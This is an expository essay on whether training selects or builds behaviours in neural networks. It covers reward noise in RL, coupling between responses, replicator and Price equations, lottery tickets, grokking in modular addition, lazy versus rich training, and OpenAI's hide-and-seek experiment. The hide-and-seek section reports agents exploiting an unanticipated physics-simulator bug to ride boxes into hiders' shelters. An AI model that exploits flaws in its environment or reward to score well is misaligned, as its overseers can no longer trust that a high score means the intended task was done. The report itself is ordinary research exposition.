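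A faulty checker makes rare good answers harder to learn. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and the model gives a good one once in a million attempts, it will reward about 10,000 bad answers for every good one. Rad and colleagues show that the average update still favours good answers as long as the checker accepts them at a higher rate than bad ones, and that errors within this limit mainly slow learning down. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse. However, the average is less reassuring for very rare behaviours. A thousand steps may pass before the first good answer, and each step rewards several bad ones, so the model can change a lot by chance in the meantime, which biologists would call drift.

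One remedy is to begin with a few demonstrations. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of its rewards is small, even if the model could do much better. It also finds that a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, on as few as 1% of the training prompts, can be enough to overcome this. The two-response calculation suggests why so little can suffice. Imitation takes 3.5/*a* to raise a response's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000, and reward then takes about 506/*a* to raise it to one half. The total is about 510/*a*, compared with 500,000/*a* for reward alone. Reward would account for nearly all of the training time and visible improvement, but only because the demonstrations had first made the behaviour common enough for reward to reinforce it that quickly.

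### Changes to behaviours that never earned a reward

So far, each response has had its own scores, so an update that raised the probability of one affected the others only by lowering their probabilities. In a real network, all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update meant for one also changes many others.

Suppose a model answers algebra and chemistry questions, and sometimes checks its result before giving it, in 2% of algebra responses and 0.1% of chemistry responses. The score for checking, relative to not checking, includes the same weight *w* in both subjects. A trainer then rewards checking in algebra only, and the updates raise *w* by 1. This multiplies the odds of checking, *p*/(1−*p*), by *e* (about 2.72) in both subjects. Checking rises from 2% to about 5.3% in algebra and from 0.1% to about 0.27% in chemistry, although no chemistry response has earned a reward.

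A larger change of the same kind can make a practically absent behaviour common enough to observe. Suppose that checking starts at one in a million in chemistry, and that reward raises *w* by 7, enough to take algebra from 2% to about 96%. The odds in both subjects grow by a factor of about 1,100, so checking in chemistry reaches about 1 in 900. The chance of seeing it at least once in 768 chemistry rollouts rises from 0.08% to 57%. With a budget of 768 attempts, this is an origin and not just a spread, and reward explains it, because the chemistry rate would not have changed without the reward in algebra. A trainer who then began to reward checking in chemistry would soon have instances of it to reward.

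The size of the effect depends on how much the two subjects share. If the score in algebra also includes a weight that only algebra uses, the updates split the rise of 7 equally between the two weights, because they have the same gradient. The shared weight then rises by only 3.5, and the probability of checking in chemistry reaches about 1 in 30,000. If the subjects shared no parameters, that probability would not change.

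Large networks have no single weight for checking results, but one can still measure how strongly any two responses are connected. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, take the gradient of the log-probability of each response, which is a list with one number for every parameter. Write $U_i$ for the list that belongs to response *i*. If the model samples response *j* with advantage $A_j$, a small update changes the log-probability of response *i* by approximately

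$$\Delta \log p_i \approx a\,A_j\,(U_i \cdot U_j)$$

The product in brackets multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if the changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. In that case, rewarding *j* makes *i* more likely, even if the model has never produced *i* and even if *i* is wrong.

Huang and colleagues calculated this coupling for correct answers that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, gave to competition maths problems. They used another language model to sort the answers by method. Coupling was much stronger between answers that used the same method than between answers that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. Rewarding one solution should therefore also make solutions by the same method that the model has not yet sampled more likely, while having little effect on other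 methods or making them rarer. The formula holds only for small steps. The measurements compare different answers to the same problem, so they don't show how far a reward on one problem helps with another.

Coupling is also limited because it changes the logarithm of a probability, so it multiplies the probability a behaviour already has. A factor of 1,100 can make a one-in-a-million behaviour likely enough that a training run will encounter it, but it makes no practical difference to a proof with a probability of 1 in 10^301. Reaching such a proof would again take a path of rewarded intermediate behaviours.

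Coupling has an effect close to what biologists call introduction bias. Reward determines which sampled responses the update favours, while the shared parameters largely determine which unsampled responses become more likely along with them. Earlier training shaped those parameters, much as a gene's history shapes the mutations it can undergo.

### The replicator equation

These calculations borrow freely from evolutionary biology, which raises the question of whether gradient descent is a form of selection at all. The most common argument that it is starts from the *replicator equation*, which describes how the shares of competing types change in a population:

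$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of type *i*, $f_i$ is its fitness, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the population. Types with above-average fitness become more common. If the types are possible responses and fitness is reward, the equation looks like a description of reinforcement learning, and Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection.

Policy-gradient training resembles natural selection, but not exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary policy gradient with softmax contains an extra factor of the response's own probability, *p*, the same factor that appears in the comparison with imitation. A favourable gene carried by one organism in a million can still spread at its full relative rate, because every carrier gets a chance to reproduce. In policy-gradient training, rarity slows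 a response's spread in two ways. A rare response seldom influences the update, and when its score does rise, softmax turns the rise into a change in probability proportional to *p*.

Hennes and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a game in which a player wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. A policy-gradient learner came to prefer heads and then had trouble switching, because by then it rarely played tails. Adding a third option that always loses made this much worse, and the learner's losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. These losses stayed nearly constant for a learner that followed a discrete version of the replicator equation.

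The extra factor comes from measuring the size of a step by how far the scores move. The *natural gradient* instead measures it by how far the resulting probabilities move, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient ascent recovers the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues reach a similar result by changing one line of the policy-gradient algorithm so that it skips the softmax step when calculating the gradient.

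Neither change removes the need to find the behaviour. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare both algorithms when they must learn from sampled actions. An algorithm that samples must divide by the probability of the action it drew, to correct for drawing common actions more often. This division cancels the extra factor of *p* in the ordinary policy gradient, but the replicator version has no such factor, so the division remains. For an action with a probability of one in a million, the replicator version does nothing for about a million samples and then takes a step about a million times the normal size. The average update is right, but such rare, large steps would make the learner hard to train, and it still has to wait for the first success.

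The replicator equation also does not explain origin, because it has no term for mutation, and a type whose share is zero stays at zero. It describes only how existing types compete and spread. If a reinforcement learner followed it exactly, with a separate score for every response, reward for a partial solution would never make the complete one more likely. Any contribution to origin must come from the parameters that responses share, which the equation leaves out.

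### Blind mutation and calculated steps

Another argument for treating gradient descent as selection compares changes in the parameters, not in the responses. Take a model with parameters θ and make a copy with a small random mutation *m*, which is equally likely to point in any direction. If *g* is the gradient of fitness, the mutation changes fitness by approximately $g \cdot m$. Now keep the mutant with a probability that rises with this change, say $\tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(g \cdot m)$, and otherwise keep the original. The average step is

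$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[m\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(g\cdot m)\right)\right] = c\,s^2 g$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The term with one half averages to zero, because opposite mutations are equally likely. What remains points exactly along the gradient, although nobody calculated a gradient and each mutation was blind.

The result requires several conditions:

- The fitness function stays fixed, so it does not depend on what competitors are doing.
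- The genome consists of a fixed number of continuous quantities, as a network's parameters do.
- Mutations have no preferred direction and are extremely small.
- There is only one parent and one mutant at a time, or each mutation either spreads completely or disappears before the next arises.
- Organisms do not exchange genes.

Real populations violate all of these conditions to some degree. We can relax the last two together by assuming a well-mixed population that exchanges genes freely, so that many tiny mutations spread or vanish independently. If mutation is biased towards certain directions, the average step is also biased towards them, which is introduction bias again.

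Even when the conditions hold, the two processes agree only in their average direction. In ordinary training, the randomness comes from the choice of training examples. If the same examples always push two parameters up or down together, their random fluctuations are perfectly correlated, whereas blind mutation would vary them independently. The size of the step can also depend on the gradient differently in the two processes. Mutation is also far less efficient than a gradient step, which calculates its direction. In a network with 12 billion parameters, like Codex, a random step typically has only about 1/110,000 of its length along the gradient. Nearly all of any single mutation is therefore perpendicular to the gradient, and this movement averages out only over a very large number of trials.

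In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) derives the updates of several standard training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, from a model of a large asexual population with blind mutations. The population's variation acts as a learning rate, because selection can move the population faster in directions where its members differ more. To simulate evolution faithfully, however, each algorithm needs added noise of a particular form, which depends on the mutation rate and on changes in the population's variance. Adam, one of the most widely used algorithms, also needs a change to its *momentum*, the part of the update that carries over from earlier steps.

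Grimmer reports two similar earlier results. In 2021 Whitelam and colleagues showed that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent with noise, but they chose which mutations to keep using a rule from statistical physics. In 2023 Kucharavy and colleagues instead derived stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case of an established model in population genetics. Researchers now have several ways to make blind selection follow a gradient, so the smooth, purposeful path of a training run is no evidence against treating it as selection.

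Evolution and training differ in how each step comes about. In evolution, variants come first, most fail, and those failures help explain why the population changed. Ordinary pretraining has no failed variants, because the gradient determines the next set of parameters before any alternative exists. Reinforcement learning lies in between. Its rollouts are real variants, which the model produces without information about which will score well, and many fail. But the update is a calculated change to one set of parameters, and it also alters responses that were not among the rollouts.

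### The Price equation and what it leaves open

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, tries to bring all of these processes under one formula. The *Price equation* divides any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \text{Cov}(w,\theta) + \text{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the trait, and *w* is relative fitness, the factor by which each type's share grows. The covariance measures how strongly the trait and fitness vary together. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 0 and half has 1, and the second half leaves three times as many offspring. Its share rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the average trait by 0.25. The first term records this sorting. If every offspring also has a value 0.1 higher than its parent's, the second term records that change and adds another 0.1.

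From this Frank derives a law for the change in a set of parameters:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The force *f* is usually the slope of performance, the metric *M* stretches or shrinks movement in different directions, the bias *b* includes terms such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, *M* is the covariance of traits in the population. In Newton's method, a classic optimisation technique, *M* comes from the curvature of the function. Plain gradient descent replaces *M* with a simple learning rate.

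Frank argues that the law can apply to a trained network, even though the network is a single model and the covariance is measured across a population. As the members of a population become more alike, the statistical slopes approach ordinary gradients, and another metric can replace the shrinking covariance. The law then covers the change in a single set of parameters. He also suggests that training on random batches makes gradient descent partly a population method, since each update averages over many local gradients. This seems a weak sense of "population", because the examples in a batch do not compete and none leaves more copies than the others.

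In the Price equation, how much of training counts as sorting depends on how one defines the population. If the population consists of models, it has only one member, whose share is always 100%, so the covariance is zero. All of training then falls under the second term, which makes it a developmental process in Lewontin's sense. If the population consists of possible responses, training changes their probabilities but never their text, so the second term is zero and all of training is sorting.

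That second way of counting applies equally to imitation. If demonstrations raise a response's probability from one in a million to one half, its relative fitness in the equation is 500,000, although the model may never have produced it and nothing selected it from among alternatives. The equation describes both kinds of training the same way, even though in imitation the response came from outside the model. Frank acknowledges this about his law, which he calls "simply a notational partition of change". Grimmer objects that the law can be used to label the parts of any algorithm but not to identify which evolutionary mechanism, if any, would produce it.

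What a model can do depends on its parameters, not on how it acquired them. If selection and gradient descent were mathematically equivalent, so that they took a network along exactly the same path, the same behaviours would come within reach at the same points. It would then be wrong to say that one process creates behaviours and the other only sorts them. For the same reason, showing that training "isn't really selection" would not show that it can originate behaviours that selection could not.

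The form of an update doesn't show why a behaviour became likely enough to occur in training. Two processes can follow the same average path even though one learns from rewarded attempts and the other from demonstrations. The form also doesn't show whether the behaviour occurred in one attempt in 100 or one in a trillion when training began.

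## Networks found in random weights and a circuit built by training

Two supervised experiments, in which the training data supply the right answers, seem to support opposite accounts of where a behaviour comes from. In one, researchers found a good image classifier inside a network of random weights (the strengths of its connections) without changing any of them. In the other, a small transformer developed a method of addition that it hadn't used at the start of training. Later work has weakened this contrast.

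### Keeping some connections and ignoring the rest

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every connection in an image network a fixed random weight and a *score*, and trained only the scores. In each layer, the network uses the connections with the top *k* percent of scores and ignores the others. They named the algorithm *edge-popup* because an ignored connection can pop back into use.

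Take a connection with weight $w$ from unit *u* to unit *v*. Write $Z_u$ for the output of *u*, $I_v$ for the total input to *v*, and *L* for the loss. With a learning rate *a*, the score changes as follows:

$$s \leftarrow s - a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w$$

The derivative is how fast the loss would change if *v* received slightly more input. Suppose it is −0.5, so more input would lower the loss, and *u* has an output of 2. A connection from *u* to *v* with weight 0.3 would deliver 0.6, so its score rises by 0.3*a*. One with weight −0.3 would deliver −0.6, so its score falls by the same amount.

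Edge-popup makes this calculation for ignored connections too, so a connection can enter the network without having been tried there. Unlike reinforcement learning, which can reinforce a good response only after it appears, edge-popup doesn't need a good subnetwork to appear first. Ramanujan and colleagues also prove that when one connection replaces another, the loss on the current batch of examples falls, provided the loss is smooth enough.

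Their main test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-34 and Wide ResNet-50 are standard image networks.

| Network | Weights | Number in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, 30% kept | Random sign, fixed size | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, 30% kept | Random, normally distributed | 20.6 million | 67.95% |

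The best random subnetwork matched a trained network of about the same size, but it was nearly five percentage points less accurate than the full Wide ResNet-50 after ordinary training. Its accuracy also depended on a good choice of random weights. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset with ten categories, random networks that were wide enough contained subnetworks as accurate as the whole network after training.

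Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best when the algorithm kept between 30% and 70% of the connections. Keeping all of them leaves the original random network. Ramanujan and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of possible subnetworks, which is largest when half the connections remain. Widening the network while holding the number of kept connections constant also improved accuracy, which fits the same explanation.

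### Does choosing a subset build anything?

Ramanujan and colleagues give a simple argument that good subnetworks should exist. If a network contains *S* subnetworks, and each has a tiny chance *q* of being good, the chance that none is good is roughly $(1-q)^S$. That chance approaches zero as the network grows, because *S* grows very quickly.

Others have since proved more exact versions. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), Pensia and colleagues showed that removing connections from a random network can approximate any network of a common type, with width *n* and depth *l*. The random network needs to be only twice as deep and wider by a factor of order log(*nl*). The factor is small because the number of subsets of random connections grows very quickly with the number of connections. Twenty random numbers have about a million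 subsets, and for almost any target of moderate size, at least one subset will have a sum very close to it. A group of random connections can therefore replace one trained connection. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proofs to transformers.

However, these results apply to any target. A large enough random network contains a subnetwork that recognises dogs, and also one that mislabels every dog. Similarly, because of softmax, an untrained language model gives every proof a probability above zero. In both cases, the presence of a behaviour explains very little, because so many others are present too. An explanation of why the final subnetwork recognises dogs rather than mislabelling them has to include the scores, which came from the training data.

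There are about 10^18,000,000 ways to keep 30% of 69 million connections. Specifying one of them takes about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes, while a short program could regenerate the random weights. Nearly all the information specific to the photographs is therefore in the choice of connections. *LotteryCodec* (2025) uses this to compress images, by searching a random network for a representation of each image. The random network could be generated before a photograph was taken, so it would be strange to say that the network already contained the photograph.

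If origin means making a behaviour obtainable in practice, choosing a subset of the weights can originate one. A subnetwork chosen at random would label about one ImageNet photograph in 1,000 correctly. Training found one that scores 73%, which no feasible number of random draws would do. *Double-Scoring* (2026) also treats finding such subnetworks as the difficult part. It describes their existence as "no longer in doubt" and focuses on how to find them efficiently.

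Selection did more than sort existing connections one at a time, as a sieve sorts gravel, because the usefulness of each connection depends on which others are in use. Each update starts from the subnetwork that the previous one left, and new combinations keep appearing. This is cumulative selection in Neander's sense, although the gradient makes it far from blind. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) searches with an evolutionary method instead of gradients.

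The line between selecting weights and constructing them is also not entirely clear. *Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection several fixed random values, and training chooses one. On handwritten digits, a small network scored 97.0% with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network with eight values did better than the same network with ordinary training. Ordinary training is not usually described as selection alone, but it also chooses from a fixed list, since a weight stored in the common 32-bit format can take only about four billion values. It differs from *Slot Machines* mainly in the length of the list and the method of search.

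### The lottery ticket hypothesis

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that networks contain lucky subnetworks. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values, and trained this smaller network. The smaller network could match the full network's accuracy without more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a *winning ticket*.

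In a small digit-recognition network, tickets with 21% of the original weights reached their lowest validation loss (the loss on data held out from training) 38% sooner than the full network. With the same connections but new random weights, the smaller network took about 2.5 times as long as the tickets and was half a percentage point less accurate. The tickets' advantage therefore depended on their starting weights as well as their pattern of connections.

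Unlike the subnetworks that Ramanujan and colleagues describe, Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets still have to be trained. Researchers now call a ticket of this kind *weak*, and call a subnetwork that works without any weight training a *strong* ticket. Frankle and Carbin considered whether their tickets' weights started close to their final values, but found that these weights moved further during training than the others did. In Neander's example, a weak ticket would be like G2, the gene from which G3 can easily arise, and not like G3 itself.

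Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training seeks out a well-initialised subnetwork and trains it, but they say they did not test this. The experiments don't support the conclusion, which people sometimes draw by combining this conjecture with the result about strong tickets, that training merely uncovers a solution that was there all along. Edge-popup is not ordinary training, and Frankle and Carbin's tickets succeed because training changes their weights.

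Choosing the ticket also uses information from training, because one must train the full network to learn which weights to remove. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the resulting pattern of connections is itself adapted to the task. Their evidence came from small image datasets. In the deeper networks, their method found tickets only when they used a low learning rate or raised the rate gradually.

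### How a small transformer adds

The addition experiment by Nanda and colleagues looks much more like construction. Their transformer was trained to add two numbers modulo 113, and it memorised the training pairs long before it could add pairs it had not seen. The data contained correct sums but no instructions for adding, so the method had to develop during training.

The method turns each number *n* into a position on a circle, *kn*/113 of a full turn at frequency *k*. Whole turns don't change the position, so subtracting 113 from a number leaves it at the same place. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, 70 goes to 980/113 turns, the same position as 76/113, and 60 goes to 840/113, the same position as 49/113. These add up to 125/113, the same position as 12/113, which is also where 17 goes.

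The network represents these positions by their sines and cosines. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the inputs *a* and *b* become the angles $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, which the network combines using a standard identity:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. One frequency leaves close competitors. At frequency 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998 for the sum above. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies. If all five count equally, the scores for 70 + 60 are as follows:

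| Answer | k=14 | k=35 | k=41 | k=42 | k=52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the right one wins easily.

Nanda and colleagues found this method using a *Fourier transform*, which breaks a pattern down into waves. The table representing the inputs had substantial strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. The weights that produce the output consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, and 433 of the 512 units in the hidden layer each responded mainly to a single frequency.

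The best evidence came from altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Keeping only the parts that the method needs reduced the loss by 70%. If the explanation had left out something important, this second change should have increased the loss.

They call the three phases of training memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup (the removal of the memorised answers). To track circuit formation, they measured the loss using only the parts of the output at the five frequencies. This *restricted loss* began to fall while the ordinary loss on unseen pairs was still flat, which means the method was already improving but the memorised answers were interfering with it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, describes this interference as noise that hampers the general method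 until cleanup.

The network's ability to add pairs it had never seen originated in training, not in lucky guessing. The trained network got nearly all 8,939 unseen pairs right at the first attempt, whereas a network guessing at random would get all of them right about once in 10^18,000 attempts.

However, the task doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that transformers can learn to do modular addition with either of two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza". It also notes that researchers understand these algorithms much better than the training that produces them.

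### What the random start contributed

Even this network had something to build on before training. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied modular addition in a somewhat simpler type of network and measured how strong each frequency was in the random *embedding*, the table of numbers that represents the inputs. All the frequencies were present at roughly similar strengths, and only three to five remained after training.

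Frequencies that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Ding and colleagues also changed the starting strengths. A frequency survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. So chance differences in the initial weights partly explain why a network uses frequency 14 rather than 15. This is close to what biologists call introduction bias, in which the supply of variants affects which solution wins.

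But a network needs more than a frequency in its embedding to add two numbers. In the networks Ding and colleagues trained, one frequency was not enough for the task, two still left a considerable loss, and three brought it close to zero. The later layers also had to combine the positions of the two numbers. When they set all but two frequencies almost to zero, training sometimes revived one of the others.

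A random embedding with at least as many dimensions as there are numbers contains a perfect circle at every frequency, which a suitable weighted sum can extract. But the same algebra also gives circles with the numbers in any scrambled order, so training still had to find the useful arrangement among a vast number of useless ones, as with random subnetworks.

A simplified calculation shows how a weak trace can grow. Let *u* be the strength of a frequency in the embedding and *v* how strongly later layers use it, so its effect on the output is *uv*. If a stronger effect lowers the loss at a constant rate *a*, gradient descent raises *u* at a rate *av* and *v* at a rate *au*. Both then reach 1 after a time of 4.6/*a* if they start at 0.01, or 9.2/*a* if they start at 0.0001.

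Starting 100 times weaker therefore only doubles the time, whereas a response 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to learn from reward. If both strengths were exactly zero, neither would ever grow. In a real network, the frequencies that grow first lower the loss, which reduces the benefit of adding others and may be why only a few survive. Commenters on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda's earlier account of the experiment, discuss a similar idea, in which gradients accelerate once weak versions of all the components are present.

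### Lazy and rich training

Researchers have a more general way to ask whether training builds something new inside a network. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training *lazy* when the network behaves throughout as if its output were a linear function of its parameters:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Here *x* is the input, $w_0$ the initial parameters and *w* the current ones. The gradient $\nabla f(w_0,x)$ is a list of numbers that depend on the input and act as the network's features. In lazy training, these features stay as they were at random initialization, and training changes only how much weight each one gets. In *rich* training, also called feature learning, the features change too.

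Large networks can be lazy because many small parameter changes add up to a large change in output. Multiplying the output by a large number has the same effect. Suppose a model with one parameter has the output $\alpha(w^2-1)$, starts at *w* = 1, and has to reach an output of 1. If α is 1, *w* must rise to 1.41, and the slope of the output, which serves as the feature, rises by 41%. If α is 100, *w* only has to rise to 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5%, so the model reaches the same output with its feature almost unchanged.

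One can tell the two apart by measuring how much the gradient $\nabla f$ changes while the loss falls, or by training the linear version from the same starting point and comparing the results. If the linear version does just as well, the task didn't require new features.

Chizat and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with widened versions of two standard image networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet. The linear version of VGG-11 scored 61.7%, compared with 89.7% after ordinary training. The linear version of the ResNet scored 56.7%, compared with 91.0%. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of such networks. The gap probably overstates the value of new features, because the linear versions also did badly on their training data. Another group's specially designed linear version reached 77.4%, still well below the ordinary networks.

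Edge-popup changes no weights, but it differs from lazy training because removing connections in every layer can change features a great deal. Suppose a unit adds the brightness of two pixels and subtracts that of two others. If the algorithm removes one connection of each kind, the unit compares just two pixels and responds to different patterns, although its remaining weights are the same. Lazy training can adjust every weight and leave the features almost as they were. Whether the weights change is therefore a poor guide to whether training built new features.

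### Why the network memorised first

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking occurs when a network moves from lazy to rich training. In the lazy phase, it fits the training examples using its random features, which suit the task badly, so it fails on new examples. In the rich phase, it changes its features and finds a solution that generalises. The delay occurs only when there is enough data for the network to generalise, but not so much that it must generalise to fit the training examples.

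They tested this on the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' experiment. Reducing only the scale of the transformer's output shortened the delay between memorising and generalising, and eventually eliminated it. The delay was therefore largely due to how the network started, so one can't use its length to judge how hard the method of addition is to build.

The role of weight decay is less certain. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without it or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). Kumar and colleagues found grokking without any regularisation in a small network that learned arithmetic modulo 23, and the overall size of its weights increased. Weight decay may be one of several ways out of the lazy phase. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports this with a mathematical analysis in which the network quickly approaches the lazy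 solution, then slowly drifts to the rich one. It suggests that weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear. *Position* (2025) recommends starting the network in the rich phase instead of waiting for it to get there.

*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* takes subnetworks from networks that have begun to generalise, and finds that training with these "grokked tickets" greatly shortens the delay before generalisation. Part of what the original network learned therefore carries over in its pattern of connections. This fits the edge-popup result, where a pattern of connections held nearly everything that training had contributed.

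### Features in language models

Researchers can't yet recover most behaviours of language models as completely as Nanda and colleagues recovered addition, but they can compare features at different stages of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using snapshots taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of pretraining. A *crosscoder* is a second, smaller network that learns one shared list of features for several snapshots, so researchers can see which features each one contains.

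Some features appeared in all three snapshots and others in only one or two. Many early features responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. The features that most influenced the model's grammatical choices shifted the same way. This shift continued after accuracy had stopped improving, much as the circular method grew in the addition network while its answers to the training pairs stayed the same.

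Changes like these are expected from rich training, and they suggest that pretraining does more than reweight the features of a random network. But the comparison is coarse. When a feature is missing at 4 billion tokens and present at 286 billion, the snapshots don't show whether it was new or grew from a trace too weak for the crosscoder to detect.

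## Strategies that arose from random play

The networks that learned to classify images and to add had training data that contained the right answers. A model that starts from random parameters and learns only from reward has no answers to copy and no pretraining to draw on, so any elaborate strategy it develops cannot have come from an earlier stage of training. The best-known examples are OpenAI's hide-and-seek players and DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero. Much of today's reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, but these older systems are a cleaner test of what reward can do because they had no pretraining.

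### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of simulated players, or *agents*, in a physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. An agent can move, turn, grab a nearby object and lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers have to stay still for the first 40%. On each later step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward, and neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

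Both teams started from random parameters and learned by a policy-gradient method from playing against each other. Six strategies appeared in turn.

| Strategy | Total episodes before it appeared | What then paid for the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run | Few | Blocking the seekers' view |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million | Getting over the shelter walls |
| Seekers climb over using ramps | 100 million | Keeping ramps away from the shelter |
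| Hiders lock the ramps out of reach | 110 million | Getting over without moving a ramp |
| Seekers ride to the shelter on top of a box | 380 million | Leaving no box free to move |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later | |

To ride a box, the seekers bring it to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't on the ground, and if it is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, calls this a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI says its researchers "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies, so they can't have written the reward with those in mind.

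The same scoring rule favoured different behaviour once the hiders changed theirs. While the hiders stayed in the open, a seeker gained nothing by dragging a ramp to a wall and lost time it could have spent chasing. Once the hiders had shut themselves in, a seeker scored −1 on every step for chasing and 1 for climbing in. Over the 144 scored steps, using a ramp could therefore improve a seeker's score by up to 288.

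The hiders' shelters explain why ramps became worth using, but they did not by themselves make the seekers use them. The seekers faced shelters for another 75 million episodes before they learned to climb in with ramps. After the hiders began locking the ramps, the seekers took about 270 million episodes to learn to ride boxes. The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to respond to ramps, probably because they could already carry and lock objects. These delays resemble the wait for a favourable mutation, which is shorter when the existing form is already close to the useful one.

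The strategies also depended on the surroundings. The first version of the world had no edges, and agents learned to run away forever. The sequence of shelters and ramps developed only after the researchers closed off this escape.

Baker and colleagues also changed parts of the setup to see what the sequence depended on. With less random variation in the world's layout, fewer of the six strategies appeared. Training with batches of 16,000 samples or fewer never reached the stage at which hiders lock the ramps, whereas batches of 32,000 did. Progress also suffered when the *value function*, a network that estimates future reward during training, was given only what the agent itself could see. None of these changes affects what earns reward, but a small batch contains fewer examples of a rare useful behaviour, and a poor estimate of future reward makes it harder to identify the actions that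 helped.

In another comparison, they replaced the opponents with *intrinsic motivation*, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which encourages agents to try new things. The resulting behaviour was much less related to skills that people would recognise, such as building and using tools. So more variation did not lead to the same strategies without a contest to make them useful.

### Separate moves and whole strategies

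A sceptic could say that random play contained these strategies from the start. An untrained agent already moves, grabs and locks at random, and any strategy consists of such actions, so perhaps reward only made some of those actions more common.

A rough calculation shows that random play would often produce the single moves needed to build a shelter, but would almost never build one. To carry a box, an agent must keep its grip switched on and push in roughly the right direction. Suppose an untrained agent gets each of these right half the time, independently on every step. It will then get both right on about 60 of the 240 steps. But the chance of getting both right for a given 20 steps in a row is $(1/4)^{20}$, or about 1 in 10^12. A shelter made of two boxes needs this to happen twice, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^24.

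Each carry could begin at any of 221 moments in the episode, which raises the chance to about 1 in 10^19. The probability of at least one such shelter in 25 million episodes of random play is then about one in a trillion. But this result depends heavily on how far the boxes must travel. If ten steps per box were enough, random play would build about one shelter in 25 million episodes. The calculation also ignores momentum, the choice of boxes and the shape of the rooms, so it can only indicate how quickly the odds worsen as a strategy gets longer.

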